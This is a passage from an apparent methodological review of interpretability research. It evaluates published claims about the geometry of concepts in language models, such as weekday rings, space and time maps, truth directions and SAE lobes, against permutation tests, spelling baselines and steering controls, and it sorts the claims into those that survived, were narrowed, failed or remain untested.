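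The bias sometimes favours a feature that is harder to learn. In one experiment, ResNets, a common type of image network, learned colour faster than shape, but shape explained more variance. We therefore can't correct for the bias just by giving more weight to complex features.

### Testing use by intervention

To find out whether a model uses a structure, we have to change the structure and observe the output. Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs, and activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. Lampinen and colleagues steered their networks along each feature's direction and could reverse every answer about that feature without changing any answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller vector, so its low variance did not make it less important to the output.

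Interventions need a null model too, because adding a large enough vector to the activations in any direction will change what a model does. The usual control is a random direction of equal length. We can repeat the intervention with B random directions and calculate a p-value with the formula used for shuffled labels. But a uniformly random direction is a weak control if the later layers respond mainly to the few directions in which activations normally vary. A stricter control uses the difference in activations between two unrelated groups of prompts, rescaled to the same length.

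*Context Is King* used patching on prompts that either imposed a scrambled calendar or kept the normal one. Each prompt asked which day follows, say, Monday, and the researchers replaced the activation at "Monday" with the one for another day. Gemma-31B then always named the day that follows the substituted day in the prompt's calendar, whether scrambled or normal. Random vectors of equal length only reached the chance rate of one in seven, and so did a real activation inserted next to the day's name, except in the earliest layers. Only the larger models gave this result. In the smallest Gemma model, patching worked 90% of the time for the scrambled order and never for the normal one.

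The experiment shows that the model uses the identity of the day and combines it with the order in the prompt, but not that it uses the ring. The replacement changes the whole activation, so any code that distinguished the seven days would give the same result. It is also made at the day's name, where the geometry can still follow the normal calendar, whereas the researchers measured the scrambled ring at the end of the prompt. *Context Is King* acknowledges that the replacement does not identify the ring as the cause. A direct test would replace only the activation's component in the plane of the ring and compare the effect with replacing an equally large component in random planes.

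### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one for steering. Suppose a concept shifts one coordinate of the activation, and a second coordinate shares the first one's noise but is unrelated to the concept. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so steering along the classifier's direction also changes this unrelated coordinate.

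Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They considered the directions

w(λ) ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹ δ,

where δ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, C is the covariance within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for noise, as the crossnobis distance does, and a very large λ gives δ itself. Because pushes of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, they compared directions at strengths that had the same average effect on predictions for unrelated text.

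Classification usually worked best with a fairly small λ, and steering with a larger one. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). The best direction for classifying truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of δ, while the best one for sentiment steered about as well as δ. Distances that correct for noise may therefore emphasise directions that are good for reading a concept but have less influence on the model's behaviour.

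The study also shows why steering results should be compared with those from a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" as they answered factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that turned into "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points. Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right, but the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The corrections are therefore not evidence that the "unknown" direction helps a model recall facts, although these figures come from only 33 to 71 questions per model.

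Interventions do not remove confounds by themselves. In the example of animals and tools, steering from tools towards animals might just make common words more likely. To check, we would compare the effect on common tools with the effect on rare animals. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually use methods that favour high-variance features to choose what to intervene on, so a successful intervention doesn't show that they have found everything the model uses.

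### Whether a description needs a use

Researchers can reply that a claim about geometry is only a description. If seven centroids form a ring, they do so whether or not the model uses the ring. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation's meaning consists in its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same geometry represent things alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues object that this view ignores differences in mechanism, such as whether a system identifies objects by their shape or by how they reflect light. They also point out that two systems' geometries can match on one set of stimuli and differ on another. Even a purely descriptive claim should therefore specify the stimuli.

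A description of a network's geometry can be useful even without evidence that the network uses the structure described. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using labels that two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easier one. The geometry therefore affected what a later system learned, which matters to anyone who builds on a model's activations.

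The reply therefore justifies omitting an intervention, but not omitting controls for confounds. The twenty words do form two clusters in the frequency-only network, so that description is accurate. But the explanation that the network separates animals from tools because of what they are is false, even if nobody claims that the network uses the clusters.

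## How many published claims would survive

No one seems to have re-analysed the published claims about concept geometry systematically, so there is no survival rate to report. We can sort individual claims using audits of related research habits, re-tests of some well-known results, and the disputes described in earlier sections, but we can't infer from these how a typical paper would fare.

### What the audits measure

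Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited how papers support causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts. Such claims need identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the proposed cause. For example, a researcher who alters one part of a network and sees the output change has to assume that the alteration didn't activate some other pathway. Lin and Liu checked whether each paper had a section stating such assumptions or instead offered a validation score, such as the size of an intervention's effect.

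None of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a validation score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between their two coders. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed such a section even if a paper had one. In a separate audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu searched the main text and also found no such section. They chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

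The audit also didn't cover whether papers used null models. A paper can state all its assumptions without running a null model, or the reverse. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists missing sanity checks among the field's known pitfalls and advises running every method on null baselines, but it doesn't count how many papers do so.

Genomics has had a much larger audit. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that used interpretability methods, and checked 100 of them by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used a single method, and nearly half validated it by visual inspection. Most reported only one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, typically without saying how many others the researchers had examined. Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods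 on five proteins that bind to DNA. For two of the proteins, the methods almost never located the known binding sites, but a researcher could still have found a few convincing examples to publish.

The closest thing to a re-analysis in our field is Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, which re-tests four influential claims based on probes. Garg compares each probe's score with a floor, the score that a simple description of the input achieves without the language model, and a ceiling, the best possible score. The share of the gap that the model's activations recover is

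(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For most claims, the floor came from a classifier or regression trained on short sequences of letters or words, and the ceiling was 1. The four claims are influential but not a representative sample, and they concern what a probe can decode from activations more than their shape. But two of them, about maps and truth, are among the best-known claims in this area.

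### The rings of days and months

Engels and colleagues found their rings by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scoring each cluster on how hard it was to split into simpler features. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Three random clusters would all rank in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, but the researchers had already picked these three by eye, and the score is designed to favor shapes such as rings. The ranking is therefore evidence that the clusters form rings, but not that the rings represent the calendar. The ranking also depends on how the two parts of the score are combined, since another method ranked the months cluster 105th.

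The main text of the paper reports no control with shuffled labels or an untrained network. For the order of the days, Gupta and colleagues have since supplied what amounts to a permutation test. In every ring they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven centroids followed calendar order. They measured the route in the full activation space, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of a plane. Only one of the 360 possible routes follows the calendar, which gives p = 1/360 for a single model. They studied three models, but models trained on similar text could share an accidental arrangement, so we shouldn't multiply the three p-values. The order of the months is even less likely to be accidental, because twelve items allow far more routes.

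The order of the days around the ring is therefore secure, although Karkada and colleagues showed that word co-occurrence is enough to produce it. The claim that the ring represents continuous time is less secure. Besides the experiments with times of day, Gupta and colleagues made small changes to Llama's activations at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was smaller at the seven days than anywhere between them. When they moved an activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. An earlier study had reported smooth changes, but it intervened at layer 28, where the activations are already close to the output.

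Gupta and colleagues also looked for text whose activations would fill the gaps between days on the ring. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, not around it towards the other day. In web text, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses, and that part of the pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names. A concept with only seven values is also a poor test of continuity, so the result may not extend to colours or numbers.

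Whether models use the ring is less settled than whether it exists. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They replaced the activation's position on the ring with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. However, they found the plane of the ring by training a probe to place the days on a circle, using five principal components. If those components varied only with the day, such a probe would explain five sixths of the variance in the target positions on average, even for a scrambled week. The experiment lacks a control that repeats the intervention with planes found by probes trained on scrambled weeks. If those planes worked equally well, the result would require only that the model use the day's identity, not its position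 on a calendar ring.

Having a ring is not enough for a model to do the calculation. GPT-2 has clear rings but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give, while Mistral 7B got 31 right. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Llama represented cyclic concepts on a circle but did not use it to calculate.

### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Linear probes predicted each item's coordinates or date from the activation at the last token of its name. For places worldwide, the largest model's probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. Nonlinear probes did little better, which supported the claim that the representation is linear.

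Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe one way the map could be an illusion. Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in, using a separate direction for each country. A probe could assign each direction its country's latitude and longitude and draw a fairly accurate world map, although all the geography would come from the probe's training labels. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because directions for larger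 regions, such as continents, could have the same effect.

Leaving a decade or century out of the probe's training data hardly affected the accuracy of its predicted dates. For example, the error for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. But most centuries have neighbours on both sides, so a probe can interpolate if names from nearby centuries have similar activations. The test therefore supports a smooth order in time but doesn't distinguish a timeline from the smoothness that word statistics produce.

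Garg's floor tests a simpler explanation, that the answer can be predicted from a name's spelling. It uses only the frequencies of two- to four-letter sequences in the name.

| Dataset | Spelling alone, R² | Llama-2-7B, R² | Llama-2-70B, R² | Share of gap recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
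| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the raw score for places in the world and the United States, but the models still add a good deal. They add nothing detectable for New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on the city and suggested that large models could eventually form maps of individual cities. The lack of a detectable gain over spelling makes this doubtful for Llama-2, because the larger model may only be making better use of borough names and numbers in the text. Their own test also supports this doubt, since when they left out a whole borough, the largest model's error was 0.43, close to guessing.

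Spelling is a lenient baseline because it contains no knowledge of the world. Word vectors would be stricter, because co-occurrence statistics alone can make coordinates linearly decodable. The test by Méloux and colleagues on a small model suggests that trained layers add something to the word vectors. But nobody seems to have run a word-vector baseline on all six of these datasets, which would show how much of the remaining gap depends on a language model.

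### Truth, board games and user profiles

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that language models use a single direction to represent whether a statement is true, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Garg found that the wording of a statement reveals little about its truth in most of their datasets. The exceptions were two datasets about which of two numbers is larger, where a text classifier predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy. A probe trained and tested on those two datasets therefore shows little about the model.

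The claim that probes transfer between topics survives much better, because shared vocabulary can't explain their accuracy. A text classifier trained on the number statements was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on statements about cities, half of them negated, and tested on negated statements about translations, the text classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96% to 99%.

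Whether the direction represents truth is less clear. On simple facts, a capable model's judgement usually agrees with the truth, so a direction for "the model accepts this" would transfer equally well. When the two conflicted, Lu's correctness directions tended to follow the model's judgement. Lu used different data, so this doesn't refute Marks and Tegmark, but it shows that a direction can transfer well on ordinary cases and fail on those that distinguish truth from the model's judgement. Their claim lacks a control set of statements that the model gets wrong.

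Garg's other two cases had opposite results. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported that a network trained only on lists of moves represents the state of the board. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc but ignores the flips, and it predicts the colour of each square with 80% accuracy. A linear probe for black and white scored only 74%. But when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs" from the current player's point of view, a linear probe reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The network therefore tracks the flips, in a form that depends on whose turn it is.

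The remaining claim, by Chen and colleagues (2024), was that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. A classifier that used only the conversation text was 92% to 98% accurate, about as accurate as the probes. The users were role-played, and their lines were written to reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

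### Parallelograms and lobes

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied how sparse autoencoder directions in Gemma-2-2B are arranged at several scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" supposedly form. If the model has a direction for "female", the step from man to woman should match the step from king to queen. They first searched by clustering the differences between directions and found mostly noise.

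They then examined the model's own activations for words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. Word length was the largest source of variation in the earliest activations. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the parallelogram formed by these four words. They used linear discriminant analysis to keep the directions along which pairs with the same relation agree and pairs with different relations differ, and this made the parallelograms much clearer.

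The improvement in the parallelograms after discriminant analysis is hard to interpret because the analysis used the relation labels. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and with fewer word pairs than dimensions, discriminant analysis can usually find directions that make even arbitrary groups look tight. Li and colleagues report no tests of the parallelograms with shuffled relations or held-out word pairs. Repeating the analysis with shuffled relations would show how much of the improvement comes from the method. Removing word length without using the relations would be a fairer way to reveal a hidden parallelogram.

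At a larger scale, they grouped features that tend to be active in the same stretch of 256 tokens and tested whether the features in each group also point in similar directions. They called these groups lobes, after the regions of a brain. One lobe was mostly active on code and mathematics. Co-occurrence and geometry matched 954 standard deviations better than they did when the cluster labels were shuffled. A classifier also predicted a feature's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions.

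These numbers rule out chance, but we can infer little from them about the strength of the match, because the null distribution becomes very narrow with 16,000 features. With two lobes of equal size, two groupings that agree on only about 64% of the features, when chance gives 50%, would be 954 standard deviations above the shuffled level. A surrogate with matched covariance wouldn't change the conclusion much, since its directions would still be unrelated to the lobes.

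The analysis lacks a comparison with word statistics. Any method that gives similar vectors to words from similar texts will put programming terms near one another, so word2vec would presumably have a code lobe too. We also don't know how much the lobes depend on the particular autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. Repeating the analysis with several autoencoders would let us estimate how reliable the lobes are. It would also address the problem that an autoencoder can score well without finding the right directions.

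### Controls in seven recent papers

The next table lists the controls that seven papers from 2025 and 2026 describe. The papers are not a random sample, and several are included because they illustrate a particular control or its absence. A dash means only that the table records no such control, as the paper may describe one in an appendix.

| Paper | Label permutation | Matched surrogate | Untrained or word-statistics baseline | Cross-validated distance | Reliability |
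|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (lobes) | Yes | Length only | – | – | – |
| Zhao | Yes, 200 shuffles | – | Word counts | – | – |
| Pandey and colleagues | One shuffle | – | One untrained network | – | – |
| *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* | Yes | Covariance | Untrained networks | – | – |
| Zeng and Wang | Yes | Partly, reordered dimensions | – | – | – |
| *MAxBench* | Partly, random nouns | – | – | – | – |
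| Gupta and colleagues | Partly, shortest route | Length only, for steering | – | – | – |

Shuffled labels are the most common control. The last two columns are empty because none of the papers reports cross-validated distances or reliability estimates. Several papers test a classifier on held-out data instead of reporting distances, which makes the lack of cross-validated distances less serious. The lack of reliability estimates is harder to justify, since most of these researchers could easily have split their prompts in half to calculate them.

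A paper can have a "yes" in the table even if its control was uninformative. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) scored 636 sentences on a scale from collapse and despair to compassion and unity. For each of five models, probes predicted the scores and the scale's seven tiers from the model's representations. All ten permutation tests gave p = 0.00498, or 1/201, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles. The identical p-values therefore don't show that the evidence is equally strong in every model, and R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests would raise each p-value to 0.0498, which is just under the usual 0.05 threshold. It would be that close only because Zhao ran so few shuffles.

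For one model, Zhao also chose layer 24 after a search that used the scores, and the permutation test didn't repeat that search. This probably matters little, because the real scores were far above the shuffled ones. Zhao reports that a baseline built from word counts does not explain the results, but the probes may still mostly be detecting ordinary positive and negative sentiment, because the scale runs from despair and self-blame at the low end to peace and compassion at the high end. This is a more important concern, and matching sentences for sentiment would test it.

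Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report that prompts about the same topic converge in the middle and later layers of three small models. Their control shuffled the topic labels once, with a fixed random seed. A single shuffle can't give a permutation p-value below 0.5, and the paper's much smaller p-values come from a different test. They also report that the two meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", move apart from layer to layer. For GPT-2, the distance grows by a factor of 5.6 according to the text but 6.5 according to the figure's caption, which also refers to "mock data". That finding deserves little weight until someone reproduces the analysis from real activations.

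*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* has the most complete set of controls in the table. Untrained networks had about a tenth of the category structure of trained ones, which supports the claim that training matters. The paper also withdraws some evidence from an earlier version, a trend across model sizes for parts of speech that became flat or reversed under a different measure of dimension.

*MAxBench* compares ten ways of locating a concept such as animals or countries. It draws points from each recovered shape, inserts them into the model, and checks whether the output mentions the concept. Flat regions that could sit anywhere worked better than those forced through the origin. Much of that advantage came from the position of the region's centre, and less from the directions in which it extends. Successful steering may therefore be evidence that a method has found a concept's location, but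 not that it has found the concept's shape. A useful control would keep the centre fixed and replace the recovered directions with random ones.

### Sorting the claims

In the next table, a claim survived if it passed a control that could reasonably have overturned it. It was narrowed if only a weaker version passed. It failed if a simpler explanation accounts for its evidence, though the claim may still be true. Untested claims have not been tested against the null model most likely to overturn them, though they may have passed others.

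| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months lie in calendar order | Survived | Few other orders would fit as well |
| Large models rearrange the days to match the prompt | Survived | Ten random orders all passed |
| Truth probes transfer between topics | Survived | Wording alone predicts at chance |
| A network trained on Othello moves tracks the board | Survived | Ignoring flips gives a much lower score |
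| Related word categories have similar vectors | Survived | The similarity vanishes when tokens are shuffled |
| Models contain linear maps of space and time | Narrowed | Strong beyond spelling at large scales, but word statistics may explain more |
| Word hierarchies form right angles | Narrowed | Nesting alone produces most of the pattern |
| Word categories are hundreds of times more separate than chance | Narrowed | The factor is 1.1 to 1.75 against matched points |
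| Models converge on one geometry | Narrowed | The trend is clearest for neighbours, and newer models fit it poorly |
| Social roles lie in order along an axis of scale | Narrowed | The axis is real, but its construction explains much of the order |
| The weekday ring encodes the time of day | Failed | Unrelated phrases cause similar shifts |
| Llama-2 has a map of New York City | Failed | Spelling predicts about as well |
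| Categories form simplices | Failed | Almost any few points do |
| Probes reveal a model's picture of its user | Failed | The conversation's text predicts equally well |
| SAE directions form parallelograms | Untested | No shuffled relations |
| SAE lobes reflect more than word statistics | Untested | No word-vector baseline |
| States of mind form a spectrum | Untested | No control for sentiment |
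| Topics converge across layers | Untested | Only one label shuffle |
| Inference makes the geometry of a hidden rule more abstract | Untested | No shuffle within models of one size |
| Training creates the signal for short and long horizons | Untested | No untrained network |

The claim about hidden rules comes from Zeng and Wang, and their comparison before and after training gives it some support. Several other verdicts depend on how we divide the claims. For example, the weekday ring appears under both "survived" and "failed" because we treat its order and its continuity as separate claims. If we counted it once, we would call it "narrowed". Because the count depends on these choices, we can't treat five survivors out of twenty as a survival rate of 25%.

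Most of the claims that failed went beyond the pattern the researchers had measured. For example, the days were in order, but the spaces between them didn't represent hours. Claims about which concepts are close together have survived more often, perhaps because shuffling the labels tests them directly and researchers already did this routinely.

### Which claims get re-tested

Researchers usually re-test results that are famous, that look doubtful, or that their own work depends on, so re-tested claims are rarely a random sample. Suppose 20 of 100 published claims would fail a good control. If researchers re-test half of those 20 because they look suspicious, but only a tenth of the other 80, they will re-test 18 claims and 10 will fail. The failure rate would be 56% among re-tested claims, compared with 20% among all claims.

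The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because famous results tend to have clear effects, public code and several replications, while an obscure paper may report only the one plot that worked. If concept geometry resembles the genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues audited, many unsuccessful plots are never published, and the untested claims could be worse than the tested ones. The untested claims are also newer, so other groups have had little time to examine them. Five of the six come from 2025 and 2026 and the sixth is barely older, whereas the rings and maps date from 2023 and 2024.

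An unbiased estimate would require drawing papers at random and applying the same controls to all of them. Some of these controls would take little work. Garg's floors need only the published inputs, labels and data splits, not the model, and label permutations need only saved activations. Controls that use untrained networks or new prompts take more work, but we would still learn more about the field from a random sample of 50 papers than from another re-test of weekday representations.
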